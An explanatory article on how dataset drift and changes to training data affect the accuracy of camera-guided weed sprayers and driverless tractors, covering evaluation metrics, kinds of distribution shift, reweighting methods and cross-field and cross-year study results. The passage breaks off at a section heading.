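# Dataset drift and changing training data: how they affect the reliability of AI systems such as agricultural machinery

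## How farm machines learn from data, and two ways the data can change

Dataset drift is a change over time that makes the data a deployed AI model receives differ from the data it was trained on. In machine learning, engineers create a model by fitting a program to a training set, a large collection of examples with known answers, instead of writing out the rules of a task. Before release, they measure how often the model is right on examples much like those in the training set. The result describes the model's accuracy on that kind of data, and accuracy can fall, often without any outward sign, when the machine later receives data of another kind.

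The collection can also change. Training-set change happens when engineers add or delete examples, correct the answers or process the files differently. A model they train afterwards will behave differently from the one before.

Farm machines encounter both kinds of change. A field looks different in June than it did in May, and soil, crop varieties and weeds vary from farm to farm. Camera-guided sprayers and weeders have to distinguish crops from weeds in all these conditions, and driverless tractors have to detect people in their path.

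### From photographs to an open nozzle

Farmers usually weed arable crops by spraying the whole field with a selective herbicide, which kills the weeds but spares the crop. Salazar Gomez, Darbyshire and colleagues (2021), in *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture*, call this easy but wasteful, since much of the sprayed area is bare earth or crop. A camera sprayer treats only the weeds. Its nozzles and cameras are mounted along a boom, a long horizontal arm on the vehicle, and the cameras photograph the ground as the machine moves. The best-known example is See & Spray, which John Deere launched in 2021 with vision software from its subsidiary Blue River Technology. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Uses Machine Vision and Machine Learning to Automate Agriculture*, the early versions had 36 cameras spaced a metre apart on a 120-foot boom.

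The work starts with photographs, and Blue River's database holds millions. Someone has to attach the right answer, called a label, to each one. In The Robot Report's *AI for agriculture*, Blue River says agronomists and weed scientists train the people who do this, because many weeds look just like crops. The company's model then maps crop and weed pixel by pixel. Academic groups more often draw a box around each plant. Salazar Gomez and colleagues filmed three sugar beet fields around Lincoln, England, in May and June 2021, visiting each on at least four dates a week apart to capture the weeds at different stages of growth. They boxed 22,847 weeds and 16,399 beets in about 4,400 images.

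The next step is to train the model, a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each image, the training software runs the image through the formula, compares the output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the Lincoln study, the software went through the training images 300 times for most of the detectors.

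A formula with that many adjustable numbers can fit its training images closely and still do badly on others, so engineers hold some images back. The Lincoln team split its images at random, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. During training, the team scored successive versions of each model on the validation set and kept the version that did best. That version did best partly by luck on those particular images, so its validation score overstates how well it works. The test set is not used for fitting or choosing, and a model's accuracy normally means its score on this set.

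That score predicts performance on a farm only if the farm's images come from the same source as the test images. Statistically, both must be independent draws from one probability distribution. A random split ensures that the test images come from the same source as the training images, but it can't ensure this for images from a new farm. The Lincoln team spaced out its video frames to avoid near-duplicates, but a test image from one field on one date would still have had many similar images in the training set, taken in the same field on the same date, with the same soil and much the same light. Images from a farm in another county the following summer would have no such matches in the training set.

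A good test score may not show how well a machine will work on a farm. *Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* (Rasool, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a research sprayer built at South Dakota State University. The team tested it indoors on 15 potted hibiscus plants standing in for weeds, and the detector found nearly all of them. The same 15 plants were used for the training images, the test images and the spraying trial, so the result shows only that the detector recognises those plants. The team left real weeds in soybean and corn for later trials.

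In the last step, the machine uses the image to decide whether to spray and how much. If the model finds no weed, the onboard computer keeps the valves shut. If it finds one, the software estimates the plant's area, sorts it into small, medium or large, and pulses the valve of the nearest nozzle to give larger plants a larger dose, all within a quarter of a second. Commercial machines have less time. Willy Pell, Blue River's chief executive, told Miller (2025), in *At the Dawn of Sense and Act Technology*, that a self-propelled sprayer has about 30 milliseconds. Salazar Gomez and colleagues calculated that a 24-metre boom at 15 miles per hour would need 44 cameras and a computer that could process 968 images a second. The model therefore runs on the sprayer. Blue River's engineers convert the trained network into a faster format, the machines download it, and See & Spray then works without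 a connection.

The sprayer keeps its valve shut by default. It therefore responds to an unrecognised weed as it does to bare soil, and it cannot record which of the two it passed over.

### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose a test field contains 100 weeds. The detector makes 100 detections, of which 90 are weeds and 10 are crop leaves or clods. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Recall, the share of weeds that the detector found, is also 90 out of 100. The two are equal here only because there are as many false detections as missed weeds, 10 of each.

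They come apart as soon as someone moves the threshold. A detector attaches a confidence to every possible weed, and engineers decide how much confidence should open a nozzle. For the same invented field, three settings might give:

| Threshold | Weeds found | Weeds missed | False detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 72 | 28 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
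| Loose | 96 | 4 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

One detector therefore has many precision and recall figures. Average precision (AP) condenses them into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here $P_n$ and $R_n$ are precision and recall at the n-th threshold, counting from the strictest to the loosest. The mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of AP over all classes, such as crop and weed, and ranges from 0 to 1.

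A detection usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a weed is 10 cm square. A predicted box of the same size, 2 cm too far left, shares 80 of the 120 square centimetres that the two boxes cover, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 5 cm too far left, the IoU drops to 50/150, or 0.33. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) gives the two standard versions of the score. mAP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while mAP50:95 averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The first predicted box would pass at four of the ten thresholds and the second at none.

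The second box would count against the detector twice, as a false detection and as a missed weed, though a nozzle aimed at it might well have wetted the plant. Salazar Gomez and colleagues stress that spray nozzles work at a resolution of about 10 cm, so a detector with a mediocre mAP can still cover most weeds. They proposed measuring the share of weeds that lie wholly within the sprayed area instead, but most studies still report mAP. A drop in mAP is good evidence that a detector has got worse, but it does not directly measure how many weeds survive.

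A detector's score also depends on the images used to train and test it. YOLOv5m, from the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, reached an mAP of 0.875 when the Lincoln team trained and tested it on an existing set of Belgian beet images, but 0.51 when they did the same with their own images, where the plants were smaller and more numerous. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports similar tests of the newer YOLO26 on seven datasets. Moving from the smallest to the largest of three model sizes raised the average mAP50:95 only from 0.641 to 0.663, while scores differed considerably between datasets. All these scores are in-domain, meaning that the training and test images came from the same domain, a set of data gathered under the same conditions. An accuracy figure therefore describes how a model performs on particular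 data, and it can become outdated if either the model or the data changes.

### The field changes, or the collection does

Let the installed model be *f*, its training set *D*, and the distribution of images and correct answers that the sprayer encounters at work *P*. In dataset drift, *P* changes while *f* stays the same. For example, a wet spring brings taller weeds, a new species arrives with bought seed, or the farmer switches to a crop variety with darker leaves. The sprayer runs the same software as last year, but it may spray worse. In training-set change, *D* changes, which has no effect in the field until engineers train a new model on it and send that model out. The sprayer can then behave differently even on a farm where the plants look the same as before.

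The standard remedy for drift is to change the training set. Pell described to Miller how Blue River does this. The sprayer cannot upload every image, so its software uses the model's confidence in each pixel to pick the images likely to be most valuable. Blue River scores the model against images with known answers and treats any poor result as lying outside the model's domain. "We are perpetually expanding the domain," Pell said. Training a new model takes about 36 hours, and testing takes another day or two. The company began with separate models for separate regions and found that merging them helped, with images from Brazil improving results in the American Midwest. Pell gave no figures for that improvement, and even if the new model is better on average, it could do worse in particular fields.

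Pell also said that machine-learning systems "improve with use". By this description, Blue River makes the improvements using images that customers' machines send back, and a sprayer gets them only with a new version of the software.

A product update can change the data in both ways at once. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) reports that the See & Spray generation for model year 2027 has higher-resolution cameras and works in wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans as well as the earlier crops. New cameras alter every image the model receives, and a detector for wheat needs labelled pictures of wheat.

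Terms in this area are used inconsistently. Dataset drift is also called dataset shift or data drift. Concept drift sometimes means the same thing, and sometimes means only that the right answer for a given image changes, which is more clearly called concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in the images, and label shift is a change in the mix of classes. Model drift, a misleading term because the model itself has not changed, usually refers to the loss of accuracy that dataset drift causes.

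### How widely farmers use these machines

Camera sprayers are now common on large North American farms. John Deere's *See & Spray Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reported use on more than one million acres that season. For 2025, John Deere (2025) reported more than five million acres and an average cut of nearly 50% in non-residual herbicide, the kind that acts on weeds that have already emerged. Deere's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported "significantly more acres" than the year before, without giving a total, and savings above 50%. About one-third of the North American sprayers then on order included the technology.

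These are the manufacturer's own numbers, and the savings measure only how much herbicide stayed in the tank. Heavy weed pressure, which is how Deere described 2025, lowers the savings even if the detector is perfect, and a detector that missed more weeds would raise them.

Driverless tractors are at an earlier stage, though farmers can buy them. Deere's chief executive, John May, said in the company's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had begun taking orders for autonomous tillage, the working of soil between crops, with delivery in spring. John Deere (2026) then extended its range of "autonomy ready" rippers and cultivators. Deere's rival Agco sells a retrofit kit that can plan and carry out a simple field task with little human input. Mark (2026), in *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*, describes the kit as a digital driver. In 2026 Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky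 farmer, planted all 2,000 acres of his row crops with a driverless tractor. Morgan (2026), in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously*, reports that he was the first in the United States to do so.

### What a mistake costs

A missed weed reduces yield by more than one plant's worth, because it sets seed. Pell's example was Palmer amaranth, a weed that resists many herbicides and produces so much seed that it can harm a field for years. *Using UAS Imagery and Computer Vision to Support Site-Specific Weed Control* (2022), a study in corn, similarly warns that if the patches a selective system leaves unsprayed regularly have more weeds by autumn, the store of seed in the soil will grow and farmers may give up the method. The damage from a drop in recall can therefore appear a season or more later.

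Spraying a crop plant by mistake usually does less harm than missing a weed. With a selective herbicide, the plant gets only what it would have got if the whole field had been sprayed, though even that can injure the crop. In soybean trials that John Deere paid for and outside researchers ran in seven states, targeted spraying reduced crop injury and yielded on average two bushels an acre more than spraying everything. Mistakes are more serious when the treatment kills any plant it touches. Blue River's first product, LettuceBot, thinned lettuce by giving surplus seedlings a lethal dose of fertiliser, so treating the wrong seedling destroyed a plant the farmer meant to keep. Such a machine needs a stricter threshold for spraying than one that uses a selective herbicide.

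A tractor that fails to detect a person can kill them, whereas a false detection only stops the tractor for a while. Stopping for people is therefore a safety function, subject to rules that do not apply to weeding. Deere's first autonomous tractor carried six stereo cameras, which use paired views to judge distance and together covered the full circle around it. The conditions such cameras face can change within one shift. Pottinger's tractor, for example, started at about six in the morning and planted until around midnight. A driverless tractor also has nobody in the cab who might notice a person the cameras have missed.

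## Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers describe these changes with two symbols. Let *x* be an input, here the patch of an image that shows one plant, and *y* the right answer for it, crop or weed. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of meeting each combination of patch and answer. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, define dataset shift as any difference in p(x,y) between training and use. That is too broad to suggest a remedy, so researchers split the distribution into factors, which they can do in two ways:

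$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

In the first version, p(x) is how often each kind of patch turns up, and p(y|x) is the probability that a plant which looks like this is a weed. In the second, p(y) is the share of weeds among all plants, and p(x|y) describes what weeds and crop plants look like. Each kind of shift changes one factor:

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
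|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | More fields have dark, wet soil |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | Weeds are rarer but look the same |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | Often $p(x)$ | The farmer decides to keep a plant that used to count as a weed |

These definitions largely follow *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which calls label shift "prior probability shift" and reports that some researchers had even defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x). *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls a change in p(y|x) "real" drift, whether or not p(x) also changes, and a change in p(x) alone "virtual" drift.

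Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a condition that many later writers drop. They allow covariate shift only where the input causes the answer, and label shift only where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. To tell the two apart, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a weed does not change the species of the plant in the field, so the plant causes the image. But the training labels come from people looking at photographs, and an edited photograph could have changed their minds, so the image causes the label. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce the annotators' judgement, including any mistakes they make regularly.

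### Four hard cases

Rain darkens the soil, and low sun yellows the leaves and throws long shadows. The plants are the same, so this looks like covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a close parallel, a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In the second factorisation, p(y)p(x|y), however, p(y) has stayed the same while p(x|y) has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues count that as concept shift when the label y causes the input x, so the same change in appearance can be classified as either covariate shift or concept shift.

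Amos Storkey gives a third description, "domain shift", in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The camera never records the scene directly, and the light changes how the scene becomes an image. A yellowish green that belonged to one weed at noon may therefore belong to a beet in the evening. The right answer for a single pixel of that colour has then changed, but a whole frame usually contains enough clues about the light for its right answer to stay the same.

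Growth also changes how plants look. *TS-MAMP* (2026) describes a set of 675 images of pak choi and four weeds, photographed in light from 20,000 to 100,000 lux. All of them show the crop with three to five leaves, when it looks much like the weeds. A few weeks later the plants are larger and overlap. An agronomist might find them easier to tell apart at that stage, but the training set contains no examples of it. In medical imaging, *RadEdit* (2023) uses the term "manifestation shift" for a change in how the thing to be recognised physically appears, which fits a growing weed well. An expert would still name each plant correctly, so this also counts as covariate shift.

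By then, though, more weeds have usually come up, so p(y) has changed along with p(x|y). Such double changes are not rare on a farm, since one warm week can produce one. They can be solved, but only with labels from the later stage. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, however, set them aside as rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Comparisons between datasets also involve several changes at once. The four sets in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (2026) vary in crop, weed species, camera height and sensor, so a fall in accuracy from one to another may have more than one cause.

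The third case is maize that sprouts from last year's spilled grain in a field of soybeans. The maize looks the same as it did a year ago, when it was the crop, but now it is a weed. If *x* is a patch showing only the plant, this is concept shift. If *x* is the whole frame, with soybean rows on both sides, the right answer for that frame was always "weed" and only the kind of frame is new, so this is covariate shift. If the driver enters the crop on a screen and that setting is part of the model's input, the right answer for a given input does not change. Engineers could also train the model to name species and use a separate rule to determine which species to spray. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call drift "latent" when it begins in a variable that the learner cannot observe. Here that variable is the crop the farmer sowed, which engineers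 can easily make observable.

The last case is a weed species absent from the training set. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026) points out that the weeds that need controlling differ by region, crop and field. Suppose a model can only label plants as soybean, pigweed or foxtail, and Canada thistle appears in the field. None of the three labels is correct. Hodge and colleagues count a newly added class as label shift, which makes sense if its frequency has risen from zero. But label shift also requires each class to look the same as before, and the training set has no thistles to compare with. If the only classes are crop and weed, "weed" is the correct label for the thistle, and the case becomes covariate shift to a kind of plant with no training examples. The model may still label it as a crop.

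Researchers call the task of noticing such inputs open-set recognition. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025) describes a contest whose organisers supplied training images of 1,000 plant species. Many of the test images showed other species, and some might not have shown plants at all. Each system had to attach a confidence to every answer, so that the organisers could measure how well it rejected images outside the 1,000 species. A longer list of species does not remove the problem. *WeedNet* (2025) presents a model that covers 1,593 weed species, and its developers still added a separate check for images outside those classes.

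### When weeds become rarer

Label shift can ruin one measure of a detector and leave the others almost untouched. Take a detector that flags 95% of weeds and 2% of crop plants, and run it over 10,000 plants, first in a weedy field and then in a clean one:

| | 10% weeds | 1% weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weeds flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Crop plants flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Precision | 84% | 32% |
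| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| All plants classified correctly | 97.7% | 98.0% |

If *r* is the share of weeds flagged, *f* the share of crop plants flagged and π the share of weeds among all plants, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Only π has changed. The detector responds to each plant exactly as before, but about two-thirds of its detections in the clean field are false. The farmer may not mind, because the machine sprays only 18 more crop plants than in the weedy field and opens a nozzle 293 times instead of 1,130. The share of false detections is much higher when the target is very rare. If a driverless tractor's detector had the same two rates and one frame in 100,000 showed a person, about one alarm in 2,100 would be real.

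Storkey describes a known change in p(y) as easy to correct. Engineers keep the model and rescale its confidences by Bayes' theorem, a procedure that *Shift Happens* (2021) refers to as the Prior Probability Adjuster. For two classes, they multiply the odds that a plant is a weed by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

If the share of weeds falls from 10% to 1%, the correction multiplies the odds that a plant is a weed by 1/11. A plant that the model rated as 50% likely to be a weed drops to about 8%, and the nozzle stays shut. This correction works only if the model's original probabilities were well calibrated and someone knows the new share of weeds.

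Rescaling also works only if the change is label shift, which the images may not reveal. If the camera now records fewer weed-like patches because weeds have become rarer (label shift), the doubtful plant's probability of being a weed should drop to 8%. If the mix of patches has changed but each patch is as likely as before to be a weed (covariate shift), the probability should stay at 50%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. The choice matters because estimates made under the two assumptions tend to "differ conspicuously" (*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, 2022). It makes no difference only where crop and weed never look alike, because the probabilities are then all 0 or 1, rescaling does not change them, and the shift fits both definitions.

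### Reweighting old examples, and where it fails

Under covariate shift, engineers can estimate a model's error in a new field without labelling a single image from it. They need to know only how the mix of images has changed. The method, importance weighting, counts each old example more or less heavily according to how common its kind has become:

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\;\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

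Here ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, and R is its average. Multiplying by the ratio replaces the old frequency of each input with the new one. The formula holds because p(y|x) is the same in both places. Engineers can also train a model on the weighted loss instead of the ordinary one.

Suppose 80% of the labelled images show dry soil and 20% show wet soil, and the model is wrong on 5% of the dry images and 20% of the wet images. Its overall error rate is 8%. In a rainy season, half the images show wet soil. Weighting each dry image by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each wet image by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, gives 12.5%, the error rate the model would have in that season.

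Suppose that a tenth of the new images show ground completely covered by weeds, which never occurred in training, and that the rest are half dry and half wet. For the covered ground p_train(x) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there is no training image to weight. The weighted sum includes only the other 90% and gives an estimated error of 11.25%. If the model fails on every image of covered ground, the true error is 21.25%. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that when some new inputs lie outside the training data, the weighted loss is always lower than the true loss, provided the loss is never exactly zero. *WeedsGalore* (2025) reports tests on real fields like this, unsprayed maize plots where weeds covered nearly everything, in which a model trained on a different dataset failed to mark any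 vegetation.

Fang and colleagues also built a small example in which points lie in four squares, two on the left and two on the right. All 200 training points come from the left, with red points in the upper square and blue points in the lower one. In one version, the right-hand squares have the same colours, and a model trained with weights does very well. In the other, the colours on the right are swapped, and a model that extends the pattern from the left is correct half the time, no better than guessing. The training points are the same in both versions, so weighting them in any way cannot show which version applies. The team's method succeeded in both because it used one labelled point from each right-hand square.

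Inputs that were merely rare in training also cause problems. If 0.1% of the training images show wet soil and half the new ones do, each wet training image gets a weight of 500. In a set of 4,400 images, about the size of the Lincoln team's, four or five images would carry half of the total weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a model can end up depending on a single example in this way. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a common compromise, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half reduces 500 to about 22. The smaller weights give steadier results, but the weighted images no longer match the new field exactly.

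Images make this harder, because a photograph has so many pixels that two fields may share almost no inputs. Engineers can compare a short list of learned features instead. However, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) showed in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that p(y|x) can stay the same for the images while the probability of a label given the features changes, because the features leave information out. For example, a feature that records only whether a plant stands between the rows would identify weeds well in a field with straight rows, but less well in one with crooked rows.

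Weighting may not help much in training large detectors, even where the inputs overlap. Storkey argues that it mainly helps models too simple to fit all the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, because it determines which part they fit well. Neural networks are seldom that simple. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated earlier work on deep networks and found that the weights mattered mostly early in training. Weighting seems more useful for estimating how an existing detector will perform in familiar conditions that have become more common.

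### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

These definitions don't describe how fast the data change. Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor in a chemical plant. The change is sudden if a technician replaces the sensor with one that has a different calibration, and incremental if the sensor slowly wears out, passing through intermediate stages. A sprayer's cameras can change suddenly through a hardware upgrade or incrementally as dust and scratches build up on the lens. Crops also change incrementally as they grow.

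Gradual change, in the strict sense, means that old and new conditions exist side by side while the new ones become more common. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes this distinction. A new weed species often arrives this way. It may grow in one field in twenty this year and one in five a few years later, without ever looking like a mixture of the new weed and the old ones.

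Seasonal change recurs, so last May's images can partly prepare a model for next May. They can't do so fully because a crop's appearance may also shift from one year to the next. *Self-Supervised Data Generation for Precision Agriculture* (2025) gives table grapes as an example. The training set must also contain the earlier cycle. The Lincoln team filmed in May and June of one year, so August is new to a model trained on those images. Low sun is easier to cover because it recurs every clear evening.

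*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) criticizes terms such as "abrupt drift" for assuming a stable period before and after the change. A field has few stable periods, and the right term can depend on how often the machine visits. Plant growth is incremental in data from a camera that passes every day, but sudden in data from a sprayer that comes in May and again in late June.

### Why changed inputs need not mean lower accuracy

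It is tempting to conclude that if the inputs have changed, accuracy must have fallen. Let e(x) be the probability that the model's answer for input *x* is wrong. Then

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$$

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not e(x), so the error rate rises only if inputs that the model handles badly become more common. Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with examples that move closer to the boundary between two classes, where mistakes are likely. Examples can also move away from the boundary. In the wet-soil example above, a dry spring might cut the share of wet images from 20% to 5%. The images would change noticeably, but the error rate would fall from 8% to 5.75%.

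An average error rate can also hide harm. Suppose a tractor's detector begins to miss people standing against a low sun, and frames showing them make up 0.1% of the total. The average rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice, even though the tractor has become much more dangerous to those people.

Accuracy can also fall when the inputs have not changed. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 weeds in the earlier field of 10,000 plants are clover, and this year the farmer decides to keep the clover because it adds nitrogen to the soil. The detector flags the same 1,130 plants as before, including 285 clover plants if it finds clover as reliably as other weeds. Those 285 detections now count as errors, so precision drops from 84% to 59%, even if every image is identical to last year's. Gama and colleagues note that methods for handling this kind of drift typically rely on feedback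 about the model's performance. Here, somebody has to tell the system which plants the farmer wanted to keep.

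## How much accuracy is lost in new fields and seasons

Only experiments can show how much accuracy a weed detector loses in a new field or season. Researchers train a model on one domain, test it unchanged on labelled images from another, and compare the result with an in-domain score. Ideally, that score comes from a model trained and tested on the second domain, because some image sets are harder than others, as the Lincoln team found with its own beet images and the Belgian ones.

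*Deep learning in agriculture* (2018), a survey of 40 papers, found only eight that tested a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. In newer experiments, the loss ranges from about 4% of the model's score on data from the same source as its training data to nearly all of it. The losses are smallest when only the year changes. Most of the very large ones come from experiments in which the camera, the labelling and the crop change along with the field.

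### From one public dataset to another

The widest comparison, *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, covers seven public datasets. The researchers trained the small version of YOLO26 separately on each dataset, then tested all seven models on all seven test sets without further training. Because the datasets name different species, the researchers merged all weeds into one class. The mean mAP50:95 was 0.603 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 0.148 when they came from different ones.

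Some pairs did much better than that. A model trained on MultiWeedSpecies, a set of 905 images of five weeds on fallow land, scored 0.562 on PalmerAmaranth, which shows only that one species. This was a little over a fifth lower than the 0.723 scored by a model trained on PalmerAmaranth itself. The next best training set for those images was CottonWeedDet12, a collection of photographs of weeds from cotton fields, with a score of 0.551. MultiWeedSpecies and CottonWeedDet12 both include Palmer amaranth, so the species was not new to either model. The other 40 pairs average about 0.13.

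Some of the results are probably lower because of how the researchers scored crop plants. They counted any box around a crop plant as a false detection, which is right for a sprayer. But the MultiWeedSpecies images show fallow land, which has no crop, so a model trained only on them has no examples of plants to leave alone and may well mark maize as a weed. A manufacturer selling a sprayer for maize would include maize in the training set, so its customers should not expect this part of the loss.

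### From one crop to another

*On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* includes a pair of datasets that differ in fewer ways. Both consist of drone images taken at 25 feet in the same part of Mississippi under a similar protocol, but one shows a soybean field and the other shows cotton fields. The researchers trained a standard detector on each dataset and tested it on the other.

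A model trained on cotton scored an mAP50 of 0.578 on soybean, three-quarters of the 0.768 scored by a model trained on soybean. The loss was much larger in the opposite direction, where the soybean model scored 0.075 on cotton, a fifth of the 0.374 scored by a model trained on cotton.

The team observes that transfer worked where the two datasets shared a weed species or a similar scale. Similarity can't fully explain why transfer worked better from cotton to soybean than from soybean to cotton, because it is the same in both directions. A better explanation may be that the cotton images are hard for any model. Even a model trained with all the cotton labels reached only 0.374, and 25 labelled cotton images barely improved the soybean model. A model that has learned to find some of the weeds in difficult images can probably find many of those in easier ones, but easy images may contain few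 examples of the faint or half-hidden weeds that make the cotton set difficult.

The cotton set is also larger, with 5,706 image tiles compared with 1,628 for soybean. The team did not separate the effect of dataset size from that of difficulty. Training on a random sample of 1,628 cotton tiles would have helped to do so.

These results also show the risk of choosing a detector by its in-domain score. The model trained on CottonWeedDet12 had the study's highest in-domain score, 0.945, but scored only 0.060 on soybean and 0.015 on the drone images of cotton. The model trained on those drone images had an in-domain score of 0.374, but its soybean score was nearly ten times that of the CottonWeedDet12 model. CottonWeedDet12 consists of ground-level photographs, in which a weed fills much more of the frame than it does in a drone image.

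### The same fields a year later

*BAWSeg* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a new year. The researchers flew the same model of drone at 120 metres over two commercial barley paddocks in Western Australia each year from 2020 to 2023. Annotators labelled the pixels as barley, ryegrass weed or other, which covers soil, wheel tracks and any remaining vegetation. IoU here compares areas of pixels instead of boxes, and mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU across the three classes.

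| Test images | Barley | Ryegrass | Other | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same paddocks and years as training | 0.847 | 0.635 | 0.794 | 0.756 |
| The other paddock (both directions) | 0.840 and 0.846 | 0.576 and 0.584 | 0.724 and 0.724 | 0.712 and 0.718 |
| 2023, after training on 2020 to 2022 | 0.832 | 0.544 | 0.700 | 0.692 |

Accuracy fell more in a new year than in a new paddock. When the training set included images from 2023, the model scored 0.632 and 0.638 for ryegrass in the two paddocks that year, slightly above its scores for 2020, so the larger drop was not simply because 2023 was a difficult year. The amount of training data is also unlikely to explain it, because the models tested on a new paddock had been trained on only one and still lost less accuracy than the model trained on both paddocks for three years.

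Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the loss falls mainly on the weed class. From the first row to the last, the score for ryegrass fell by 0.091, but the score for "other" fell by 0.094, so the model also became worse at recognising what was neither barley nor ryegrass. Barley's score fell by only 0.015, partly because ryegrass covers much less ground than barley, so a patch of ryegrass mistaken for barley hardly changes barley's score.

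It is hard to tell from an IoU how many weeds would survive. If the model missed as much ryegrass as it falsely marked, an IoU of 0.635 would mean that it found 78% of the ryegrass area, and 0.544 that it found 70%. The missed area would rise by about a third, from 22% to 30%. The share of all pixels classified correctly fell only from 94.6% to 93.6%, so anyone who tracked that figure alone would probably not have noticed the change.

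The team also tried to keep the light constant by flying between 10:30 and 14:30 and correcting the images with a light sensor and a reference panel. Most of what changed was therefore on the ground, including the density and growth of the weeds and how far they had mixed with the crop. A sprayer that works into the evening must also handle changes in light. However, 2023 is only one year, and these are only two paddocks. Accuracy might fall further after a drought or a late sowing, or less in another ordinary year.

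Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TRNet*, also tested models on a new year. They trained the models to mark rice fields in a hilly county of Sichuan using satellite images from July 2023, then ran them, unchanged, on images of the same places from August 2024. The satellite, resolution and processing stayed the same, and annotators redrew the outlines of the rice for the second year. The IoU of U-Net, a standard network for labelling pixels, fell from 0.755 to 0.696. The IoU of the team's own model, which also uses elevation and slope, fell from 0.851 to 0.820.

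U-Net's IoU fell much further in a steeper area nearby, to 0.578 in 2023, but the scarcity of rice there can account for the drop. Rice covered 17% of the first area's test images and less than 5% of the second's, and this label shift lowers precision. U-Net's precision fell from 0.85 to 0.61, while its recall rose from 0.87 to 0.91. If its error rates on rice and on background had stayed exactly the same, the scarcity of rice alone would have lowered the IoU to about 0.53. The model did slightly better than that, so there is no sign in these figures that it had become worse at recognising rice. Scarcity doesn't explain the loss from 2023 to 2024, because rice covered nearly the same share of the land in both years.

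Satellite pixels half a metre wide cannot show individual weeds, so the rice test provides little direct evidence about sprayers. But it does show that a model's score can drop by several points from one year to the next, even when the places and the sensor stay the same.

Models can remain fairly accurate in new fields even when the weed is hard to tell from the crop. *Multispectral Fine-Grained Classification of Blackgrass in Wheat and Barley Crops* (2024) reports tests of models that identify blackgrass, which is a grass like the crops around it. The models were tested only on fields that were absent from the training set, and every model averaged more than 80% accuracy. Accuracy improved late in the season as the plants matured. The model with the best average also varied more in its performance, so another model might have done better on some fields.

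A change in growth stage can reduce accuracy more than a change of field. A 2017 drone system, also called *WeedNet* but unrelated to the model with 1,593 species, was trained on images of fairly large sugar beets. When its developers tried it on an image of smaller beets, it marked most of the crop as weed. This was only one image, and it may also have contained unfamiliar weeds, but a sprayer making the same mistake would apply herbicide to the crop.

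### Shadows, backgrounds and other shortcuts

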